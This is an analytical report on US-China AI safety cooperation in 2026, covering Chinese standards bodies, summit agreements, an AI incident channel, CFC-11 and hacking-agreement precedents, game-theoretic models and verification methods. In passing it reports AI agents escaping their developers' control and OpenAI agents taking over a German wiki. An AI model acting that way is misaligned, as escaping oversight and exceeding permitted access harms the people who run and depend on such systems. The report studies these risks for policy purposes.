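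Two leaders named on CnAISDA's website now help run TC260's working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen chairs it, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI. The group's priorities for 2026 include a standard for assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities. In July a researcher from Zhou's laboratory presented the maturity model at CnAISDA's workshop, so the laboratory's work may contribute fairly directly to a national standard. Zhou has also called for countries to recognise each other's test results. If the group made this a standard, Western and Chinese developers could compare their safety work without trusting each other's methods.

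The evidence of influence on China's top leaders is more circumstantial. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party, on AI. The official account of the session included a call for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Three months later Zheng publicly warned that AI that controls its own training could exceed human control, but it isn't known whether he told the Politburo the same.

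President Xi used similar language in his Shanghai speech in July 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, quotes his call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. The speech also contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. One contributor to the forum cautioned that it was unclear from the speech whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers do.

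Officials may have been persuaded more by events than by scientists. Experts had warned about loss of control for years, but the internet regulator issued its warning in September 2026, just after Western developers disclosed that some of their AI agents had escaped.

### Is it only diplomacy?

There is a good case that CnAISDA exists mainly for diplomacy. The organisers launched it abroad, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. China had been left out of the international network of safety institutes when the network began. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a way for China to join global discussions, and Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely for that reason.

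The experts' work on standards is harder to dismiss as meant for foreigners. Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260's framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, partly because TC260 released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. Within four months of the framework's first version, TC260 also released a draft plan for technical standards, some of which are now in force. Those in force cover labels on AI-generated content, so they show that the process works for a problem the government already cared about, but not that it will work for loss of control.

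Geopolitechs is more doubtful about academics' influence on policy in general. Both views can be right, since an expert may lose the argument for a binding law and still shape a voluntary standard. The difference matters considerably for developers, because they can ignore a voluntary standard whenever it becomes expensive.

### How far the ideas have reached companies

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese frontier developers generally treated safety as compliance with government rules. He writes that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities", though some safety institutions were paying it more attention (Graylin and colleagues). His account rests on private conversations, but it fits the scarcity of published tests. More than three years of statements by China's most eminent AI scientists had apparently made little difference inside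 most companies.

DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is the main evidence that this has begun to change. The connection is unusually well documented because DeepSeek borrowed risk categories from a published framework and had already hired one of the organisations that wrote it. But European law also seems to have shaped the policy, and the borrowed categories list the dangers to look for without setting a limit on how much danger is acceptable.

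CnAISDA can also reach companies through CAICT, which reissued the Chinese safety commitments under CnAISDA's name in July 2025 and collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying them out. Concordia AI found the published summaries too generic to reveal much about what any one company did. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the commitments led any company to do extra work.

### Obstacles from Washington

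American policy has made it harder for these bodies to work with their foreign counterparts. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founders, on its Entity List. The listing bars people and organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. It does not forbid non-commercial contact, but AI Frontiers points out that the line between the two is unclear in a field as technical as AI, and that the listing is sure to discourage contact. For example, an American researcher who wants to share testing software with BAAI may need a lawyer to find out whether that counts as a technology transfer.

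Congress has also considered restricting joint AI research with China, and many American officials worry that cooperation on safety could improve Chinese military technology. That concern has some basis, because a good test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack can also help developers train models that are better at cyberattacks. The concern applies much less to sharing accident reports or agreeing on what to call different accidents.

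Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin that American chip controls make safety worse because a company short of computing power is more likely to cut corners, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The argument is weak for testing finished models, which takes little computing power, but stronger for oversight during training, which can take a lot. But nothing would oblige a Chinese developer to use extra chips for safety if it got them.

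Washington has not cut off all contact. Visitors from American and British delegations attended CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on testing models for weaknesses. The Commerce Department could keep BAAI on the list and still make such work easier by stating which kinds of joint safety research the listing allows.

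## What has China agreed with other governments, and has it kept costly agreements?

Governments, unlike scientists who sign statements, can compel developers to act. But as of early December 2026, no publicly known AI agreement between China and another government requires a developer to run a test, delay a model or withhold one. China's conduct under these agreements is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under an expensive one.

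Two older agreements outside AI are more useful evidence, because both required China to give up something valuable. Chinese factories broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on an ozone-destroying gas, and emissions fell again after the government cracked down. In 2015 China promised the United States that it would not support hacking to steal trade secrets. Reported break-ins fell, but about three years later American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

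### The agreements on AI

| Agreement | What it obliges | What it costs | Who hesitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Nothing specific; signatories say they will study AI risks together | Almost nothing | Neither |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Nothing; there was no joint statement | Officials' time | Both, since no second round followed for two years |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use them | Nothing apparent | China |
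| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Hold talks on AI | Officials' time | Neither openly, but the talks started late |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | No known duty to test or hold back models | Unclear | The United States stayed out |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Hold more talks; set up a channel for AI incidents | Some secrecy, if they use it | The United States, on anything further |
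| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions, by the American account | Possibly some military speed | Unclear |

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley Park in Britain that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. China took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' more specific statement, which promised work on shared thresholds for severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement, while the United States and Britain refused. China and the United States have both found it easy to support non-binding texts. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly.

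The American and Chinese governments held their first official meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials about American restrictions on technology. Two months later China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, so its willingness to discuss safety has depended partly on unrelated disputes.

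On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to do the same. The statement gives neither side a way to check on the other, and it does not rule out using AI elsewhere in the systems that detect attacks and pass on orders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to negotiate more detailed red lines.

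### The three summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The ministry gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

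They started after about 18 weeks. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China denied the accusation. Twelve days later, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

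China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials discussing AI safety are also bargaining over tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt their work. But the trade talks have senior officials and regular meetings, which the Geneva talks lacked.

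Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next morning Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that China felt the same way. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's public position did not match what his Treasury secretary was proposing in private. In public, at least, Trump was the more reluctant of the two, although Xi's remark did not commit him to anything.

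At the summit, the US and Chinese governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, to hold another round in November and to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese government confirmed it on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Earlier on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit seemed to have produced no formal agreement on AI.

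The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text calls it AI. This difference is trivial in itself, but a disagreement over what counts as an "incident" would matter much more, because the definition would determine what each side had to report.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after Bessent spoke, EconoTimes reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China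 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks, while Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

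This could be the biggest sacrifice the two countries have promised to make on AI, since an army that waits for a person's approval may react more slowly than one that does not. But the evidence for the promise is currently Bessent's account. China's official report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent's wording also leaves unclear which operations are "major" and what a person would have to do to be "involved".

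Neither government appears to have published results from a separate November round of the dialogue. The presidents' next meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the incident channel could cost

The channel is the only measure from the 2026 talks that deals directly with AI developers' failures. To use it honestly, a government would have to tell its main rival about an embarrassing failure, perhaps while its own experts were still investigating. OpenAI kept quiet for months about the agents that took over a German wiki. Washington seems very unlikely to report such an episode to Beijing before the company had told the public, unless the channel's rules clearly required it.

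Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel requires the two sides to accept that they share weaknesses, but not to trust each other first. He thinks it needs named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments would use it effectively. He also notes that it leaves out the companies, which would usually be the first to know of an incident.

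The record of earlier hotlines partly supports his doubts. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel does little good if one side refuses to answer when it is angry, because misunderstandings are most dangerous then.

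Writing during Trump's May visit, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging incident reports and model evaluation methods if both sides did so. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow ones, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation. These experts' views are not official policy, but they suggest that China would be more likely to accept shared tests than American ones.

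### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also launched its own international AI organisation, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. It started in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating the technology.

The organisation's known aims concern access to AI much more than limits on it. It could still help with safety, since countries that all use Chinese models could one day agree on how to test them. But its members' interests may conflict with safety agreements. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". That warning could apply to American chip controls and to any agreement that kept the most capable open-weight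 models private.

The United States has not joined. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, a position that rules out most international bodies, whether or not China leads them. China talks to Washington directly and also seeks support among developing countries, while the Trump administration prefers to deal with China one-on-one.

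### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing it. Complying was expensive for China, but other countries paid part of the cost. China joined in 1991, after richer countries agreed to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs, and in 1999 the fund approved $150 million to close Chinese CFC production. China announced the end of general production in 2007, more than two years early.

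Scientists found the later cheating by measuring the air. If nobody is producing CFC-11, its concentration should fall steadily as old foam leaks less and less of it. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements from remote stations around the world and found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The evidence pointed to eastern Asia as the source of the increase.

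*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) then traced much of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded pulses of polluted air, and the researchers used wind models to work out where it had come from. Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The rest of the global rise may have come from places with no suitable station downwind.

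The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and prosecuted offenders.

Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year, returning to about their 2008–2012 average. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park and colleagues, 2021) reports that the region's annual emissions were 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017.

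Exposure may not be the only reason illegal CFC-11 production fell. Emissions of related chemicals fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which led Park and colleagues to conclude that illegal production had declined during 2017 and 2018. Some of that decline may have come before the first study appeared in May 2018. The damage will also continue, because foam and other products in eastern China may hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before the illegal production began, and it will slowly leak out.

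Still, China corrected a breach that foreign scientists had helped to uncover. There is no good evidence that the central government wanted the factories to cheat. For several years it failed to enforce its own law, then enforced it when the failure became an international embarrassment.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. The United States said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so nearly all the burden fell on China. China agreed because of American pressure. In 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and before Xi's visit it was preparing sanctions.

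Private security companies provided most of the public evidence about compliance. They investigate break-ins at their customers and compare the attackers' software, servers and methods with those of known groups. CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the agreement was announced.

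The longer trend looked better. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, studied 262 break-ins by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China. Reuters reported that the number of break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure. It still saw 13 Chinese groups breaking into company networks after the agreement. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it detected, so part of the fall could reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

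In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. The alleged campaign ran from 2006 to 2018, so if the charges are right, some of the hacking had never stopped. China denied the accusations.

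By then the two countries were in a trade war, so the United States had fewer penalties left to threaten and China had less goodwill to protect. The agreement probably reduced commercial hacking for a time, or at least reinforced a decline that had already started, but it did not last once those incentives weakened.

China's 2020 trade agreement with the first Trump administration is another discouraging case. China promised to buy much more from the United States, but Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute calculated that over two years it bought less than 60% of what it had promised. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, and many economists had thought the targets were unrealistic.

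### How AI differs

Beijing would have fewer companies to police under an AI agreement than it did with CFC-11. Anyone with simple equipment and the right chemicals could make the gas in a small workshop. Only a handful of Chinese companies can train a frontier model, and they need large data centres and are already known to officials. The central government could probably make these companies comply faster than it stopped foam manufacturers from using CFC-11, if it wanted to. Open weights weaken this advantage, since Beijing could not police everyone who downloads a model.

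Breaches of an AI safety agreement would often be much harder to detect than CFC-11 emissions or commercial hacking. CFC-11 drifted across borders, so scientists in South Korea and Japan could detect it without China's permission, and hacking leaves traces on the victim's computers. A developer that skips a safety test or keeps training during a pause produces nothing that a neighbouring country can sample. Some AI promises are easier to check from outside, such as a promise not to publish the weights of a model that can write exploits.

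Scientists published the first evidence of the CFC-11 increase about five years after it began. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades. AI models improve much faster, so a breach hidden for even one year could determine which company or country was ahead.

The largest difference may be how much the state gained from cheating. A foam manufacturer saved some money by using CFC-11, but China as a whole gained little and damaged its reputation, so the government had good reason to stop it. The stolen trade secrets could help China's economy and armed forces, so the government had reason to tolerate or order the hacking. An agreement to keep AI models from helping terrorists make biological weapons would be more like the ozone case, because a breach by Chinese companies would harm China. A long pause in training would be more like the hacking case, because Chinese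 and American leaders would both have a strong motive to cheat if they thought they could secretly gain a decisive lead.

Both older agreements relied on more than reciprocity. Other countries paid part of China's costs under the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In 2015 the United States threatened sanctions. The 2026 AI agreements include no known payments or penalties.

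### The American record

Chinese officials considering a costly AI agreement would also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep it. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. In 2018 it withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement, which China had also signed, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments.

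American AI policy has changed just as abruptly. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. If Biden had promised China that American companies would keep reporting those results, the revocation would have broken that promise.

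The timing of export controls has also strained talks. In September 2025, during a trade truce, the United States extended its controls to thousands of companies part-owned by firms already on its lists. China answered with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both sides suspended their measures that November. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts as saying that the new curbs would test the détente. The United States had not publicly promised to leave chip controls alone, so the curbs were not a breach. But China objects to measures that stop it from catching up, and may read them as a sign that Washington wants a lead more than shared restraint.

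The United States can keep a costly agreement when it has legal force and support from industry. It has stayed in the Montreal Protocol under every president since Ronald Reagan, and in 2022 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to approve an amendment phasing down another group of gases. Most of the American failures described here were open departures, while the Chinese failures on CFC-11 and hacking were hidden breaches. When a partner leaves openly, the other side can at least stop complying at once, but a partner that cheats in secret can benefit from the other's restraint for years.

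## When would each side have reason to match the other?

Whether each government pays for safety depends partly on what it expects the other to do. A simple game helps show what would have to change before either side matched the other. The numbers in it are invented, so only their relative sizes matter.

China and the United States each choose whether to spend 2 on safety. If only one side spends, it loses 5 and the other gains 5 by getting ahead. If at least one side doesn't spend, accidents become more likely and each side expects to lose L. The table shows one side's result when the danger is modest (L = 3) and when it is large (L = 10).

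| This side's choice | L = 3, rival pays | L = 3, rival skips | L = 10, rival pays | L = 10, rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2 | −10 | −2 | −17 |
| Skip | +2 | −3 | −5 | −10 |

When L is 3, each side does better by skipping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip and end up with −3, although both would have had −2 if neither had skipped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people have in mind when they say China would never match Western safety work. The same reasoning applies to the United States.

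When L is 10, a side whose rival pays for safety gets −2 if it also pays and −5 if it skips, so it does better to pay. This is true whenever L is above 7, the sum of the safety cost (2) and the gain from getting ahead (5). If the rival skips, skipping is still the best reply however large L is, so two governments that both fear AI could still race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the real race takes this form, known as a trust dilemma or stag hunt, once countries understand the risks.

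### How dangerous each government thinks AI is

When L is above 7, whether a government should pay depends on how confident it is that its rival will pay. Paying leaves it better off by L − 7 if the rival also pays, and worse off by 7 if the rival skips. So it should pay if it thinks the chance of the rival paying is above 7/L, which is 70% when L is 10 and 35% when L is 20. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

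Each government acts on its own estimate of L. If Washington's estimate is 10 and Beijing's is 3, Beijing will skip, and Washington, expecting this, will skip too. The less worried government can therefore prevent matching by itself, and it isn't clear which government that is. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" in September 2026. On 20 November, days after the Communist Party journal Qiushi warned that AI could threaten human survival, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

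Chinese companies may see less danger than Qiushi describes. jacquesthibs has the impression that they have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities). A company with those beliefs would expect a large gain from getting ahead and only a modest loss from accidents, so it would have the least reason to match Western spending on safety.

Two formal models support the idea that enough fear can make restraint in a state's own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states prefer to pause if losing control would be harmful enough, and the less the winner stands to gain, the less harmful it has to be. The authors argue that the perceived danger is rising, but much of their evidence comes from Western experts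 and American polls, which are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders think. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" (advancing no faster than safety research) are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high risk, permanent racing is not stable, because the leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. This can't happen in the simple game, where one side skipping safety work is enough to cause the whole loss. Fudenberg and Koh designed their model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

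### Why hidden cheating matters

Even at L = 3, cooperation is possible if the two sides play repeatedly. Suppose both pay until one cheats, and then both skip in every later period. The cheater gains 4 at first, by getting +2 instead of −2, but loses 1 in every later period, by getting −3 instead of −2. If a government values each period's results at 0.8 of the previous period's, those later losses add up to 4, so cooperation holds at 0.8 or above.

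If the breach stays hidden for two periods, the cheating side collects the gain twice before the punishment starts, and the threshold rises to about 0.89. If it stays hidden for three, the threshold is about 0.93.

A government also discounts the future if it doubts that the agreement will last, so these thresholds reflect more than patience. If there is a 10% chance each period that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason, such as a crisis over Taiwan or a new American president, even a perfectly patient government has an effective value of 0.9. That is barely enough to deter cheating that stays hidden for two periods, and too little for three.

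When the danger seems modest, verification therefore deters cheating by shortening the time a cheat can profit. When the danger seems large, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that spends on safety, so verification mainly reassures each side that the other is spending. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can survive at intermediate risk only if companies cannot hide new capabilities for too long, but at high risk it can survive however long they hide them.

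The time available to catch a cheat may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower at first needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. This is because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to learn from as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

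In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable at the start, although a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three. Inspectors have to work harder as the time available shrinks, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but the model does show that an agreement with fixed inspection rules could become unsafe without anyone breaking it.

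### What outsiders can check now

Arms control inspectors had an advantage that AI inspectors lack. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could distinguish types of missile by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept as proof that a system is safe. Some things can still be checked:

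- **Chips.** A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes this as a new use of existing technology that could later support AI agreements. It shows where a chip is but not what the chip is computing, and a scheme tied to American exports would not cover chips made in China.
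- **Data centres.** Outsiders can probably find a site with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. However, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that this figure rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.
- **Tests.** Outsiders can test a finished model, but they need the company's help to examine its training. So far only American companies are known to give it.
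- **Released weights.** A promise to withhold weights is unusually easy to check, though by the time outsiders spot a breach they cannot undo it.

These checks work much better for promises about testing and release than for promises to slow down. To verify a pause, inspectors would have to know what large numbers of chips were doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the number of calculations used in training and tracking chips to enforce the limit. The limit would have to fall over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

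Chinese and Western researchers are working together on verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examined how to turn safety goals into claims that each country could check. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need further testing. Joint work matters because neither government is likely to accept inspection tools that only its rival understands.

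Both governments would also need inspectors. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) finds that neither has a single body with both the expertise to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. In the US, CAISI can test models but cannot block a release. Chinese regulators have more power over companies, but no Chinese body has a clear mandate to evaluate frontier risks. An inspector who discovered a breach might therefore find no official on the other side able to stop it.

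### The two sides are not alike

Chinese developers are short of computing power, a difference left out of the simple game, where safety measures burden both sides equally. Uren (2026) reports in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks* that two journalists who toured Chinese AI labs in May 2026 heard complaints about this shortage from almost every researcher they met. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects China's 2026 output of AI computing power to be about 2% of what American firms have. Chinese companies can also buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips, so the gap in what they can use is smaller. Still, they have less computing power to spare for monitoring, and they lose more by withholding weights.

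If these disadvantages raise China's safety cost from 2 to 4, China will match American spending only when L exceeds 9, while the American threshold stays at 7. At L = 8, the United States would match Chinese spending, but China would not match American spending. Roussel and colleagues find a similar zone, called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that the trailing side is more likely to cut corners, although a stylised experiment is weak evidence about governments.

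China's gain from getting ahead may be smaller, however, which would lower its threshold. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further, saying that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ambitions of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, though it may describe the Chinese government more accurately.

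The size of the American lead is disputed too. Before the May 2026 summit, McGuire put it at eight months, and in July Uren put Kimi K3 about six months behind. Qi cites a Stanford report that the performance gap between the top models had narrowed to 2.7%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close. The size of the lead affects both sides' incentives. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level.

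Each country also has several competing companies. Suppose five Chinese companies could each cause a serious accident, and each is independently 90% likely to keep a safety promise. The chance that all five keep it is 59%, which is below the 70% that the United States would need at L = 10. China would have the same worry about American companies. A government could largely solve this problem by writing the promise into law and enforcing it, so domestic regulation would make an international agreement easier to reach.

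### Pressure first, with narrow talks

McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues that China won't accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent diplomats. He adds that Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. China's leaders have also never been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union quickly signed their first nuclear agreements. He wants the United States to tighten export controls until its lead reaches 18 to 24 months, and to hold talks only on safety.

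In Gan's model, chip controls give inspectors more time, which gives this strategy some support. A follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a paused leader if it had less computing power, but only 4.4 months if it had as much as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Chip controls do much less to make China want to pay. If they apply whether or not China pays for safety, they take away the same amount either way, so its choice doesn't change. They could also make paying harder by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power to spare. Pressure works in the game only when it depends on behaviour. In the example where China's threshold is 9, an expected penalty of 2 for skipping would lower it to 7, as would a reward of 2 for paying. McGuire wants Beijing to fear reprisal if it cheats, but he rules out looser chip controls as a reward.

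He also writes that any agreement now "would be impossible to verify", yet expects a larger American lead would make Beijing fear being caught cheating. His strategy therefore depends on future American AI detecting cheating that inspectors can't find today. A larger lead could also give Washington less reason to sign, because the United States would have more to lose from slowing down and less to fear from China.

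### Engaging early to shape Chinese rules

Uren also supports tighter chip controls, but sees no reason to wait before cooperating on safety. He expects hackers to use capable open-weight models in ways that embarrass the Communist Party, and the party to respond by regulating the models. American officials could influence those rules while Chinese regulators are still drafting them. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to go further by defining urgent safety concerns, sharing research and considering a joint slowdown.

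Some Chinese experts want something similar, though more modest. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University separates competition over chips and models from shared risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports that he wants regular meetings between officials and technical experts on the shared risks. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, spoke at a Beijing security forum that month of "a growing need" for cooperation.

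The game supports this approach for cheap measures against shared dangers. Suppose filtering dangerous biology out of training data costs 0.5 and gives a rival that skips it an advantage of 0.5. Matching then makes sense if L exceeds 1. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start technical exchanges. It considers cyber risks more sensitive because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure. The game gives much less reason to expect early engagement to lead to a long pause, because both the cost of pausing and the gain from cheating are large.

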